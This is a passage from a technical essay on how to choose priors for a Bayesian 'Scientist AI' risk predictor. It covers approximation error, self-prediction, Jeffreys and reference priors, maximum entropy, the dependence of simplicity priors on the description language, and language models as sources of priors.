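Even if the hypothesis space contains the truth, no real network can evaluate every hypothesis in it. A few pages of equations might describe the chemistry in a plant exactly, but calculating what they imply for the whole plant could take longer than the age of the universe. A network has to use the rules of thumb of chemical engineering, each of which is false in some cases. So the ideal posterior may be well specified even though the network approximating it uses false hypotheses.

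According to Bengio and colleagues, a claim that the Predictor "approaches P_n" should allow for an error that depends on computing power and modelling restrictions. They expect the Explainer to reduce this error by focusing the calculation on the most relevant statements, but they leave measuring it to future work. Nobody can set the safety margins correctly without some idea of the error's size.

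A limited network also weakens the guarantee that comes from having a single minimum. Suppose P_n puts the risk of an accident at 0.01, and the network can manage only 0.0001 or 0.03. We could train it with either of two objectives:

| Objective | Error at 0.0001 | Error at 0.03 | Answer with the lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from P_n, in nats | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| Squared difference from P_n | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |

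Both objectives are zero only at P_n, so both meet Requirement 3.34. One leads to an answer three times too high, and the other to an answer a hundred times too low. A guardrail with a limit of 0.005 would block the action in the first case and allow it in the second. With unlimited capacity, both objectives would lead to the same answer.

### A predictor inside its own world

The Predictor runs on a computer that is part of the world it describes, so a complete program for the world would have to include that computer. To run such a program, the Predictor would have to simulate itself and everything else with only its own computing power.

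Bengio and colleagues recognize this difficulty and address part of it by building their language in layers. The bottom layer contains ordinary statements, such as one about rain in Montreal. The next layer adds statements about the answers the system releases to questions in the bottom layer, and each higher layer does the same for the one below it. No statement can then be about the system's answer to a question about that same statement, so the definitions aren't circular. Because the training questions specify which forecast the system publishes, the Predictor doesn't need to work out its own answer first.

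The requirement that a correct model exists can still be met despite this problem, because nobody ever runs P_n. The only predictor in the world is the finite network Q, and a longer program can contain a finite network. The problem is harder for Q itself. Whether a bank fails next year may depend on thousands of forecasts that the system will release before then, and the safety theorem concerns the harm from a whole series of releases. To estimate that harm, Q has to predict its own later answers using something simpler than itself. If Q underestimates a certain kind of risk, it could easily fail to predict that its later answers will underestimate that risk too.

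## Whether a rule can choose the prior

The dealer and the gambler reached the same prior for different reasons, and no one could infer those reasons from the posterior. That would matter less if a rule fixed the prior from the problem's description alone, because both would then have to use the same prior. Statisticians and physicists have proposed such rules for two centuries. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, called the catalogue of them "prohibitively large".

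### Equal probabilities

The best-known rule for choosing a prior is the principle of indifference, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used. It assigns the same probability to every possibility when we have no reason to think one likelier than another. It produced the prior of one third on each of the three coin values.

A rule that gives every possibility equal probability can produce different priors depending on how we list the possibilities. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) repeats an example about whether there is life around the star Sirius. If we list two possibilities (life and no life), the probability of life is 1/2. If we list three (life, planets without life, and no planets), it is 1/3.

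If we treat every value of a continuous quantity as equally likely, the probabilities we get depend on the scale we use. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we know nothing else about them. If every side length is equally likely, the next cube has a side of 1 centimetre or less with probability 1/2. The same cubes have volumes of up to 8 cubic centimetres, and a side of 1 centimetre or less means a volume of 1 cubic centimetre or less. If every volume is equally likely, the probability is 1/8. The blog post *All Of The Supposed Paradoxes About The Principle Of Indifference Are Bogus* credits the puzzle to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen but denies that it is a real paradox.

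Kass and Wasserman don't think the problem is serious in practice, because scientists use judgement to pick a sensible list. Laplace apparently assumed that someone had already set up each problem so that the outcomes were equally likely. That is reasonable for cards and dice, but it leaves the choice of prior to a person.

### Jeffreys' rule

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist, wanted a rule for choosing priors that would give the same beliefs whichever scale was used. For a quantity that can be any positive number, such as a length, he made the prior density proportional to 1 divided by the quantity. If the density for a cube's side s is proportional to 1/s, the density for its volume v is proportional to 1/v, so applying the rule to the side or to the volume gives the same beliefs.

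Such a prior has an infinite total because its density grows too fast near zero, so we have to set a smallest size to get a probability for the cubes. If the smallest side is 1 millimetre, the chance that a side is 1 centimetre or less is 0.77. If it is a hundredth of a millimetre, the chance is 0.91.

In 1946 Jeffreys published a more general rule. It uses the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely the data can locate an unknown number θ. It is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood:

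I(θ) = average of (slope of the log-likelihood at θ)²

prior density at θ ∝ √I(θ)

Suppose we describe the same hypotheses by a different number, φ. The chain rule multiplies every slope by dθ/dφ, so √I is multiplied by the absolute value of dθ/dφ. A probability density changes by the same factor, because a small range of hypotheses must have the same probability on either scale. The rule therefore gives the same prior whichever scale we apply it on.

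For one flip of a coin with chance p of heads, the log-likelihood is log p after a head, with slope 1/p, and log(1 − p) after a tail, with slope −1/(1 − p). Averaging the squares gives

I(p) = p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1 ÷ (p(1 − p))

The prior is therefore proportional to p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2), which is Beta(1/2, 1/2). It has the same effect as adding half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail to the observed flips, and it puts more weight than the uniform prior on coins that nearly always land the same way.

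### The same flips under a different plan

The Fisher information is an average over the data that might have turned up, so it depends on the plan of the experiment. Suppose someone planned to flip until the seventh head, and this took ten flips. The likelihood is the same as for seven heads in ten planned flips. But the expected number of flips under this plan is 7/p, which multiplies the information by 1/p, so Jeffreys' rule now gives Beta(0, 1/2).

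The table adds a fourth prior, under which all values of the log odds of heads, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), are equally likely. Melvin Novick and W. J. Hall derived it in the 1960s as an "indifference prior".

| Rule | Prior | Chance of heads after 7 in 10 | Daily risk after 1 accident in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every chance | Beta(1, 1) | 0.667 | 0.0020 |
| Jeffreys, number of flips fixed | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.682 | 0.0015 |
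| Jeffreys, number of heads fixed | Beta(0, 1/2) | 0.667 | 0.0010 |
| Equal weight on every value of the log odds | Beta(0, 0) | 0.700 | 0.0010 |

The rules nearly agree about the coin, but their estimates of the accident risk differ by a factor of two. A guardrail with a limit of 0.0012 a day would block the action under two of the rules and allow it under the other two.

Kass and Wasserman show that when we choose the prior by Jeffreys' rule, even the order in which we analyse two experiments can change the posterior. Suppose we get seven heads in ten planned flips, then flip until the next head, which takes two more. If we apply the rule to the first experiment and update on both, the chance of heads is 0.654. If we apply the rule to the second experiment instead and update on the same twelve flips, the chance is 0.640.

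Jeffreys' rule requires an average over all the datasets that the process behind the data might have produced. Someone who runs an experiment at least knows its plan, but nobody planned how the world's text came to exist, and Bengio and colleagues treat the process that selects their training records as unknown.

### Reference priors

José Bernardo proposed another idea in 1979. The KL divergence between the posterior and the prior measures how much the data have changed our beliefs. Bernardo looked for the prior under which we expect that change to be largest, so that the prior contributes as little as possible to the conclusion. For one unknown and a large number n of observations, the expected change is approximately

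½ log(n ÷ 2πe) + the average under the prior of log(√I(θ) ÷ prior density at θ)

Only the second term depends on the prior, and it is largest when the prior is proportional to √I(θ). So Bernardo's method gives Jeffreys' prior.

The method needs n to be large. For a single flip, we would expect to learn most if we put half the prior on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that always lands tails, because one flip would then show which coin we had. After one head, we would be certain that the coin could never land tails.

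Berger, Bernardo and Sun made the idea of a reference prior rigorous in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (2009). They describe the resulting inferences as depending only on the assumed model and the data.

Bernardo's method can improve on Jeffreys' general rule when there are several unknowns. Suppose a laboratory weighs many objects twice each to find the variance of its scale's errors. The objects' weights are also unknown, but the laboratory doesn't need them. If we apply Jeffreys' general rule to all the unknowns, the estimated variance converges to half the true value as the number of objects grows. Bernardo's method, with the error variance as the quantity of interest, leads to the right value. Jeffreys knew of a similar problem and made an exception to his rule for unknown averages.

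The improvement comes from tailoring the prior to the quantity being estimated. For normally distributed data, the reference prior for estimating the mean differs from the one for estimating the mean divided by the standard deviation. If there are several unknowns, the prior usually also depends on how we rank them by importance. Clarke and Wasserman, in *Noninformative Priors and Nuisance Parameters*, studied the conflict between priors that are uninformative about one unknown and priors that are uninformative about all of them.

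The Scientist AI's Predictor has to answer a very large number of questions from one prior. If each question had its own prior, the answers could contradict each other. For example, by the law of total probability, the probability that a bridge fails should equal the probability of a flood times the chance of failure in a flood, plus the probability of no flood times the chance of failure without one. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests language models for this kind of consistency, notes that if a predictor breaks this law, its answers depend on how someone splits up the question.

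### Maximum entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that decision theory would lack satisfactory foundations until someone removed the arbitrariness from priors. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he offered the principle of maximum entropy as one step toward that goal. The *entropy* of a distribution is the sum of −p log p over the possibilities, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out. Jaynes's rule is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. If we know only that a die's expected score is 3.5, the rule gives each face a probability of 1/6. The rule has worked very well in image processing and signal analysis.

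Kass and Wasserman summarize two objections by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. Suppose we learn that the die has landed on an odd number. Bayes' rule gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. But if we treat this as another constraint, alongside the expected score of 3.5, maximum entropy gives them 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47. We could drop the expected score, but maximum entropy doesn't specify when to drop a constraint.

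The other objection is that the result depends on the list of outcomes, as it did for Sirius. We can usually see the top and one or two sides of a die on a table. We could record the top number and whether the visible sides add up to less than that number, the same or more. There are 14 possible combinations, and maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/14. Only one of them has a 1 on top and three have a 6, so the probability of rolling a 6 is now three times that of rolling a 1.

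Entropy for continuous quantities is defined relative to a starting distribution, and Kass and Wasserman find that choosing this distribution is almost as hard as choosing a prior.

### Priors with an infinite total

Several of these rules lead to *improper* priors, which don't sum to one. The posterior usually does sum to one after a few observations, so people often use improper priors without trouble. Kass and Wasserman retell an example by Mervyn Stone in which improper priors cause problems.

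A four-sided die has the letters a, A, b and B on its faces. Someone rolls it many times and writes down the letters in order. Whenever a and A, or b and B, are adjacent, both disappear. We don't see the resulting string. The person then rolls the die once more, adds the new letter to the end, and shows us the result. Whatever the hidden string was, the last roll removed a letter with probability 1/4, because only one face cancels the final letter.

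If we give every possible hidden string the same prior weight, the four strings that could have led to the one we see are equally likely. One is a letter shorter and three are a letter longer, so the posterior probability that the last roll removed a letter is 3/4, and anyone who bet at those odds would lose steadily.

Cutting off an improper prior at some large value makes its total finite, but if the data are weak, the conclusion may depend on where we cut it.

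### Convention or personal belief

In 1931 Jeffreys wrote that the evidence gives each proposition exactly one probability and that anyone who assigns a different one is "simply wrong". By the 1950s he had dropped this claim and compared choosing a prior to choosing units of measurement, which scientists could settle by international agreement. According to Kass and Wasserman, most statisticians who use priors chosen by rule have made the same shift and see them as something like default settings in a computer program.

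A convention could still help Bengio and colleagues. If everyone agreed on a prior before anyone knew what the system would predict, a single developer would struggle to skew it toward their own aims. But the agreed prior could be a poor guide to the world.

The subjective school, founded by Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, rejects the search for a neutral prior. Savage remarked that it had proved impossible to define the "tempting expression 'know nothing'", to which Jeffreys replied, "but who needs a definition?" The subjective school treats a probability as one person's degree of belief. That person's beliefs must be coherent, meaning that no set of bets at their own odds would guarantee them a loss, but two coherent people can disagree.

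Goldstein (2006), in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, gives an example in which ignoring what we know would be a mistake. Joan says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and Harry says he can foresee coin flips. Each is right in nine trials out of ten, so the likelihoods are identical, but Goldstein would believe Joan and not Harry.

Suppose that anyone who isn't guessing is equally likely to have any success rate. Nine right out of ten then multiplies the odds of a real ability by 9.3. This raises a prior probability of 50% for Joan to 90%, and a prior of one in a million for Harry to about one in 107,000. A rule that uses only the model and the data must give both the same prior. Goldstein thinks that an "objective" analysis replaces the real question with an easier one, perhaps what a stranger who had just arrived on this planet would conclude. He later found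 that some of his students thought it perfectly reasonable that Harry might have the power.

In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, part of the same debate, Berger (2006) concedes that the choice of model usually affects the answer much more than the choice of prior, and he does not think a completely coherent objective method is attainable. He replies to the dependence on the model and the question by saying that objectivity makes sense only relative to a frame of reference, which has to include both.

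His case for objective priors is mainly practical. In a study of fuel economy with about 3,000 unknowns, he and his colleagues asked engineers for their beliefs about some of the unknowns. The engineers needed extensive training, and at first they were so overconfident that different experts' distributions almost never overlapped.

Objective priors can also do well in simulations. A psychiatrist asked Berger how to estimate the chance that a patient with a positive test has the disease, using small samples to estimate how common the disease is and how often the test is right. Berger suggested Jeffreys' prior for each of the three unknown proportions. In simulations with samples of 20, the resulting 95% intervals missed the true value between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Intervals from a standard classical method missed it 0.2% to 4.4% of the time and were longer on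 average.

O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called Berger's position a "dangerous heresy", though he admitted to choosing inflammatory words. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, thought Berger and Goldstein would very likely reach similar conclusions from the same data. That is plausible when data are plentiful. Kass and Wasserman conclude in their survey that Jeffreys' rule and its variants are reasonable in that case, but that trusting any default is dangerous when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns.

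Some statisticians avoid choosing a single prior and report the range of answers from a set of priors. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which proposes AI systems that answer with sets, suggests this approach for questions that are sensitive to the prior. Berger finds the arguments for it compelling but says the ranges are usually too wide to be useful.

### An uninformed prior over sentences

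The flat prior Bengio assumed in his talk would have to cover the truth values of sentences. There are far more sentences than records, which is the situation Kass and Wasserman warn about.

An example by Bradley Efron shows how flat priors can mislead when there are many unknowns. Suppose we measure 1,000 quantities once each, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and all the true values happen to be zero. We give each quantity a flat prior and estimate the sum of their squares. The squared measurements add up to about 1,000, and the posterior uncertainty adds another 1,000, so the estimate is about 2,000 when the truth is zero. Each prior looked harmless, but together they amounted to a strong belief that the sum was large. Bernardo warns in *Reference Analysis* that flat priors often hide assumptions like this, which can dominate or even invalidate an analysis.

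The simplest rule for sentences, giving each one a probability of 1/2, fails because sentences are logically related. If "It rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and "More than 5 millimetres of rain fall in Montreal on 1 January 2030" both have probability 1/2, then rain of 5 millimetres or less has probability 0.

We could instead give equal weight to every consistent combination of truth values, but then we could not learn from experience. With 1,000 sentences, each stating that a particular raven is black, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Only two of them make the first 999 ravens black, and the last raven is black in one of the two, so after seeing 999 black ravens we would still give probability 1/2 to the next one being black.

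A different uniform prior allows learning. If every number of black ravens from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely at the start, then after 999 black ravens the probability that the last is black rises to 1,000/1,001. According to the historian Stephen Stigler, Thomas Bayes justified the uniform prior in this way, by treating every number of successes as equally likely. But someone has to decide which sentences to count together. The choice is easy for ravens and less obvious for a new kind of power plant, whose accidents could be counted with those of older plants, with those of chemical works or on their own.

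Bengio and colleagues put their prior on causal models and compute each sentence's probability by averaging over those models. This avoids the contradiction about the rain and allows learning. But there are infinitely many models, and infinitely many of them can't have the same positive probability, because the total would be infinite. Jeffreys' rule doesn't help, since it applies only to models whose unknowns vary smoothly. Berger, too, thinks that when models differ in size, we will probably have to settle for conventions.

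A prior over programs can still be flat in one sense. Suppose every long string of bits is equally likely, and a computer reads the string from the left until it reaches the end of a program. A particular 20-bit program then begins one string in 2²⁰, and a particular 30-bit program begins one in 2³⁰, so equal weight on strings gives longer programs less weight. The flat prior in Bengio's talk and the preference for short descriptions in the 2026 paper could therefore be the same prior. Which program a string stands for depends on the programming language, and none of the rules from Laplace's to Bernardo's chooses a language.

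## Whether simplicity depends on the language of description

The prior that Bengio and colleagues suggest gives more weight to causal models with shorter descriptions. But the length of a description depends on the language, and a theory that takes one line in one language can take a page in another. Computer scientists proved in the 1960s that the shortest descriptions of the same thing in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant that depends only on the languages. People who favour simplicity priors often cite this limit as a reason not to worry about the choice of language.

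### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a million times. If we toss a coin a million times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it. K_A(s) is the complexity of a string s when the programs are written in a programming language A.

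In the same notation, the Solomonoff prior gives the string a probability of

P_A(s) = the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs in A that print s

The shortest program contributes 2^(−K_A(s)), and the others raise the total by at most a constant factor. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends this prior as consistent with both Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts and Occam's razor, which favours the simplest one.

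### Translating between languages

Take two languages, A and B, that can each express any calculation. Someone can write an interpreter in A, which is a program that reads a program in B and carries it out. Suppose the interpreter is c bits long. If we put it in front of the shortest B program for s, we get an A program that prints s, so

K_A(s) ≤ K_B(s) + c

If an interpreter for language B can be written in language A with length c bits, the shortest program for a string s in A is at most c bits longer than the shortest one in B. The number c is the same for every string. Likewise, if an interpreter for A written in B has length d, the shortest program in B is at most d bits longer than the shortest one in A. This result is the *invariance theorem*. Adding the interpreter to the start of every B program for s also shows that P_A(s), the prior probability of s based on A, is at least 2^(−c)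 × P_B(s).

A difference of a few thousand bits in description length hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it matters much more in a prior, where each extra bit halves a theory's weight. Xu's versions of the Game of Life in two languages take 6 and 96 bytes, a difference of 720 bits. If a rival theory has the same length in both languages, switching languages changes the odds between the two theories by a factor of 2⁷²⁰.

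Evidence can undo such a change, as it did for the coins. If each observation provides an average of 0.1 nats of evidence, undoing a ten-bit change (6.9 nats) takes about 70 observations.

| Difference in length | Factor by which prior odds change | Observations needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 7 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 69 |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ | 693 |
| 720 bits | about 10²¹⁷ | about 5,000 |

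A large dataset can therefore outweigh a large difference if the theories disagree about the data. But c can be arbitrarily large, as *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) notes. Changing the language can lengthen one theory by up to c bits and shorten its rival by up to d, which moves the odds by up to c + d bits.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. A string of a million random bits has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) in an ordinary programming language. In a second language, the program "0" could print that string, and "1" followed by any ordinary program could do whatever the ordinary program does. Every ordinary program would then be only one bit longer in the second language, yet the string would have a probability of more than one half.

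Suppose the first half of that string matched the data collected so far. Someone using the second language would predict the other half with near certainty. The first wrong symbol would refute the program "0", and from then on the two languages would give identical predictions.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that it matters whether we choose the languages before or after the data. If we choose two languages first and then consider longer and longer strings, the complexities per symbol converge. If we start with a particular string, two languages chosen afterwards can differ by any amount in the complexity they assign to it. The developers of an AI system choose its language when much of the data already exists, so the invariance theorem does not limit how much their choice could matter.

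### Green and grue

As with the solvent, more data does not help if the theories make the same predictions about all of it. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, and blue otherwise. "Bleen" is the reverse. In English, "all emeralds are green" is short and "all emeralds are grue" needs a definition. But in a language with "grue" and "bleen" as its basic colour words, "green" has to be defined as grue if first examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

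An emerald is grue if it is green and first observed before 2030, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far fits both the theory that all emeralds are green and the theory that all are grue. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description, and it takes ten bits to define grue in English or to define green in a language where grue is the basic word, an English speaker will still favour green by 1,024 to 1 on the last day of 2029, and a speaker of the other language will favour grue by the same odds.

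Whether a theory has future events reuse past mechanisms also depends on the language of description. The grue theory has a mechanism that changes in 2030 if we describe emeralds as green or blue, but the green theory has one if we describe them as grue or bleen.

### Seven bits for a predictor and for an agent

If a deterministic program generates the data, a system that only predicts can limit its mistakes in any description language. At each step, it predicts the symbol that has more total weight among the programs that fit the data so far. When it is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that made the same wrong prediction, and these are eliminated. After m mistakes, at most 2^(−m) of the original weight is left. The true program always survives and has a weight of at least 2^(−K), where K is its length in the chosen language, so m cannot exceed K.

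A language in which the truth is seven bits longer therefore raises the limit on mistakes by seven, however long the predictor runs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that the limit doesn't help someone who makes fewer than K predictions, since all of them could be wrong.

Leike and Hutter found no such guarantee for agents. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts with a universal prior over all the environments a program can describe, and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. They proved that for almost any fixed way of behaving, there is a description language that makes AIXI follow it.

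An agent faces a machine with two levers. The left lever pays 0.02 per turn and the right one pays 1, the highest possible reward. Some description language gives about 99% of the prior to a theory in which the machine works normally as long as the agent pulls the left lever, but one pull of the right lever stops all rewards forever. The ordinary theories share the remaining 1%. The agent then expects at most about 0.01 per turn from pulling the right lever, so it keeps pulling the left.

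The strange theory and the ordinary ones make the same predictions about the left lever, so their relative weights never change, and the agent never finds out that the right lever pays fifty times as much. Leike and Hutter call a prior like this dogmatic. They calculate that the dogmatic language needs only about seven extra bits to run programs from the ordinary language in a case like this one.

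They also built a language in which every program begins with random bits that scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all the scrambles, every action has the same expected result, so an agent with a limited lifetime has no reason to prefer one to another.

The difference between a predictor and an agent arises because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI does learn to predict the rewards of its own behaviour correctly. An extra drive to explore would solve the problem in the long run, but Leike and Hutter warn that it can require actions that the agent expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

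Even a prediction task can have this problem if the system uses its predictions to earn future rewards. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI might keep predicting only a third of the symbols correctly, which is worse than guessing. Bengio and colleagues forbid training signals that depend on an answer's effects, so their Predictor should be less prone to this problem.

A guardrail affects which actions people take, and therefore some of the evidence that could correct its risk estimates. Suppose the theory that a new type of battery explodes has a short description in the chosen language, and so a high prior, and the guardrail blocks every test of the battery. No record can then refute the theory, and the risk estimate stays too high until somebody tests the battery elsewhere. If the estimate is too low, the guardrail allows the test, and the error lasts until the battery explodes.

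### The search for a natural language

Müller's second language looks rigged, and we would like a principle that excludes it. It can simulate the ordinary language with one extra bit, while the ordinary language needs about a million bits to simulate it. This led Müller to imagine a random walk among all general-purpose computers. At each step, the current computer reads random bits, and the walk moves to whichever computer those bits make it simulate. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each computer, that share would measure how natural the computer was.

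He proved that no such stable shares exist. There is a chain of computers, each more likely than the last to turn into the next one, and the walk can follow this chain forever. He compares the chain to a computer virus that keeps producing slightly modified copies of itself.

The failure also has a more general cause. Someone who describes a box of gas can list the positions of the particles first or their velocities first, and neither order is more natural. Switching between such codes only renames the strings. A measure that stayed the same under all such renamings would have to give infinitely many strings the same probability, which could only be zero. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail for this reason.

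Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters to and from a reference language, but then someone has to choose that language. The interpreter between their dogmatic language and the ordinary one is also short in one direction, so the limit on length would have to be strict.

A preference for simplicity barely constrains the prior unless the language of description is fixed. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) shows that for any finite list of hypotheses, every prior that gives each one a positive probability is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior in some code. For example, the earlier coin prior puts 90% on 0.5 and 5% on each of the other two values. A code that writes "0.5" in one bit and the others in five bits gives weights of 1/2, 1/32 and 1/32, which normalise to 89%, 5.6% and 5.6%. Swapping the code lengths of "0.5" and "0.8" would favour 0.8 just as strongly.

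With infinitely many theories, a weak form of the preference for simplicity holds in any language. At most a thousand theories can each have a probability of at least one in a thousand, so all sufficiently long theories must have very low probability. But we can still rank the first million theories in any order.

### Universal or computable

Supporters of the Solomonoff prior have another answer to the objection that it depends on the choice of language. Each version of the prior gives some weight to everything the other versions give weight to, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies, and people who start with different languages expect their predictions to converge.

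Sterkenburg grants the convergence but denies that it supports a preference for simplicity. Any computable set of positive weights on the same list of theories leads to the same family of priors, even if the weights were not chosen to favour short programs. Convergence is guaranteed because every theory has some weight, and Occam's razor adds nothing to that guarantee.

The guarantee also requires the exact prior, which no computer can calculate. An argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows why no computable substitute can match it. Given any predictor that a computer can run, we can write a program that repeatedly runs the predictor on the string so far and prints the symbol to which the predictor gave the lower probability. A simple program generates the whole string, but the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above one half. So every computable predictor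 fails to learn some computable pattern.

The usual reply is that computers can approximate the Solomonoff prior. Sterkenburg answers that any computable method counts as an approximation to it in some language, so the advice to approximate it rules out almost nothing. He also cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth (2023). Two approximations can each give probability zero to patterns that the other allows, and then nothing guarantees that they will converge. Someone who uses approximations to solve the computing problem therefore can't rely on convergence to solve the language problem.

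Two companies that chose different languages might therefore end up with networks that disagree permanently. Neither could justify its choice by saying that enough data would make it irrelevant, so each would have to defend the language itself.

### Theories written in English

Bengio has a largely human language in mind. In his talk, he proposed expressing latent variables in natural language so that people could understand them, and the 2026 design adds mathematics and code. In his blog post, he noted that existing human theories would have a better prior than new ones, because a description could cite a scientific paper or a Wikipedia entry.

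A language that includes an encyclopedia can give the theories in it a large advantage. If the encyclopedia has eight million entries, an index number that picks out one of them takes 23 bits. The encyclopedia's own length isn't counted, because it is part of the language. Spelling out a new theory in 300 words, at perhaps ten bits per word, takes 3,000 bits. If each observation favors the new theory by 0.1 nats on average, it would take some 20,000 observations to make up the difference.

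The length of a description in English therefore depends on what English speakers have had reason to name. In 1770 a chemist could say in a few words that burning releases phlogiston, a supposed fire substance. The rival theory, that burning uses up oxygen, needed a longer description because oxygen didn't have a name yet. Experiments settled the question within a few decades because the two theories made different predictions about weights that chemists could measure.

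A prior about hazards that have never occurred is harder to correct. An engineer can describe one possible cause of a crack as "metal fatigue", but an unknown cause might take a paragraph to describe. If the longer description adds 100 bits, the unknown cause starts with a probability about 10³⁰ times lower, and there are no accident records to raise it. A guardrail that uses this prior could then underestimate new dangers.

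English also has short ways to talk about the unknown, which reduces this problem. "One new plant in a thousand fails for a reason nobody foresaw" is a short theory that past records could support. A prior that gives it enough weight can assign a sensible risk to a new plant without describing the cause. The theory would be less useful for comparing two designs, because that requires some idea of what might go wrong in each.

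Bengio argues for starting from human concepts because people could inspect the resulting theories and because the space of such theories includes all existing science. If the system can express every theory in the scientific literature, its developers can check that it hasn't overlooked any of them, so it would miss only theories that people have missed too. He also expects a new theory that builds on known concepts to be shorter to describe than one that needs many new definitions. Unlike Müller's second language, English was not designed to make a particular string likely.

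Another argument for human concepts is that people tend to keep words that help them predict things, so a language contains a good deal of evidence about the world. But the dataset may contain the same evidence. Suppose "fair coin" is a short phrase because people have tossed many coins, and their results favour fairness by 100 to 1. If the dataset also includes those results, a system that learns from it counts them twice, and its posterior odds of 10,000 to 1 are too confident. The same prior would be reasonable for someone with no other data.

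Sterkenburg suspects that arguments for a preferred language are really arguments for particular *inductive biases*, assumptions that help a learning method in some situations and hurt it in others. He recommends asking which situations a bias suits. Human concepts are likely to suit problems like those people have already dealt with, but a system built to warn about unprecedented harm also has to handle unfamiliar problems.

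Choosing English as the description language does not settle how many bits each sentence takes, because English has no official code. Counting letters would favour short words over common ones. Developers could instead convert the probability a trained language model assigns to each sentence into a length in bits, but the model's training data would then partly determine the prior.

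## Whether a language model can supply the prior

A trained language model could supply more than a code for English. Its developers fit it to a large share of everything people have written, so it reflects which explanations people give for leaking pipes, rare diseases and failed banks. Researchers have tried to turn this into a prior by using the probability the model assigns to a theory's text, asking the model how plausible the theory is, having it write many theories and weighting them by how well they fit the data, and asking it for distributions over the unknowns in a statistical model.

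### The probability of a sentence

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Take the two explanations of the leaking pipes, that the solvent corrodes them or that the factories using it are old. Suppose we give a model the words "The pipes leak because" and get these probabilities for what follows:

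| Theory | Wording | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | "the solvent corrodes them" | 3% |
| Corrosion | "the solvent eats into them" | 2% |
| Corrosion | "the solvent is wearing them away" | 2% |
| Corrosion | "of corrosion by the solvent" | 1% |
| Age | "they are old" | 6% |

Scoring each theory by its most probable wording favors age by 2 to 1, while adding up the probabilities of its wordings favors corrosion by 4 to 3. The factory records fit both theories equally well, so they can't correct either ratio. The predicted chance of a leak in a randomly chosen factory that adopts the solvent is 0.23 using the most probable wordings and 0.26 using the totals.

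The total probability of all the wordings of a theory makes more sense as its prior, because a theory doesn't become less plausible when people find another way to state it. But nobody can list every wording, and someone has to decide which sentences state the same theory. For example, "They are old" could also mean that the solvent corrodes only old pipes.

Even a perfect total would measure how often people write something, which is a poor guide to how often it is true. Newspapers report plane crashes far more often than safe landings, though nearly all flights land safely. People rarely write that a solvent does not corrode pipes unless somebody suspected it did. A language model also gives a theory more probability when textbooks repeat it, whether they do so because experiments support it or because earlier textbooks included it.

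*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) compares two priors, text probability and a prior fitted to human judgements. In one test, people saw a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rated whether other numbers belonged to the same hidden group. Ellis had a language model propose up to 100 descriptions of the group, such as "powers of two", and weighted each by its prior times its likelihood. With text probability as the prior, the results matched people's ratings fairly well.

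Text probability did worse on 112 harder concepts about coloured shapes. Ellis calls it "highly sensitive to syntax" and suggests that people can phrase a complicated rule in more ways. The fitted prior used 384 numerical features of each description, with weights fitted to people's answers. It explained 81% of the variation in people's responses and came within 3% of their accuracy. Such a prior captures which concepts people find natural, which suits it to a theory of human learning. A prior for accident risks would have to be fitted to what happened instead of to people's judgments.

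### Sampling theories

Sampling removes the need to match up paraphrases. If we draw explanations of the leaks from the model above, 8 in every 14 that state one of the two theories will blame the solvent, whatever their wording. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) applies this idea to statistical models. The user describes a problem in plain English, a language model writes about a thousand programs that might describe the data, and each program gets a weight proportional to the probability it assigns to the data. Nobody has to calculate the prior, because programs with higher prior probability turn up more often. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) treats theories written in English the same way, since calculating the prior probability of a whole verbal theory is impractical.

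In one of Domke's examples, it rained on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and the user wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow. Of 1,024 programs, 960 ran. Many treated the days as independent and put the chance of rain near 0.36, while others modeled the weather as tending to persist and put it near 0.67. The plain average of all the programs was 0.573. The weighted average was 0.793, with nearly all of the weight on one program that linked several days in a row.

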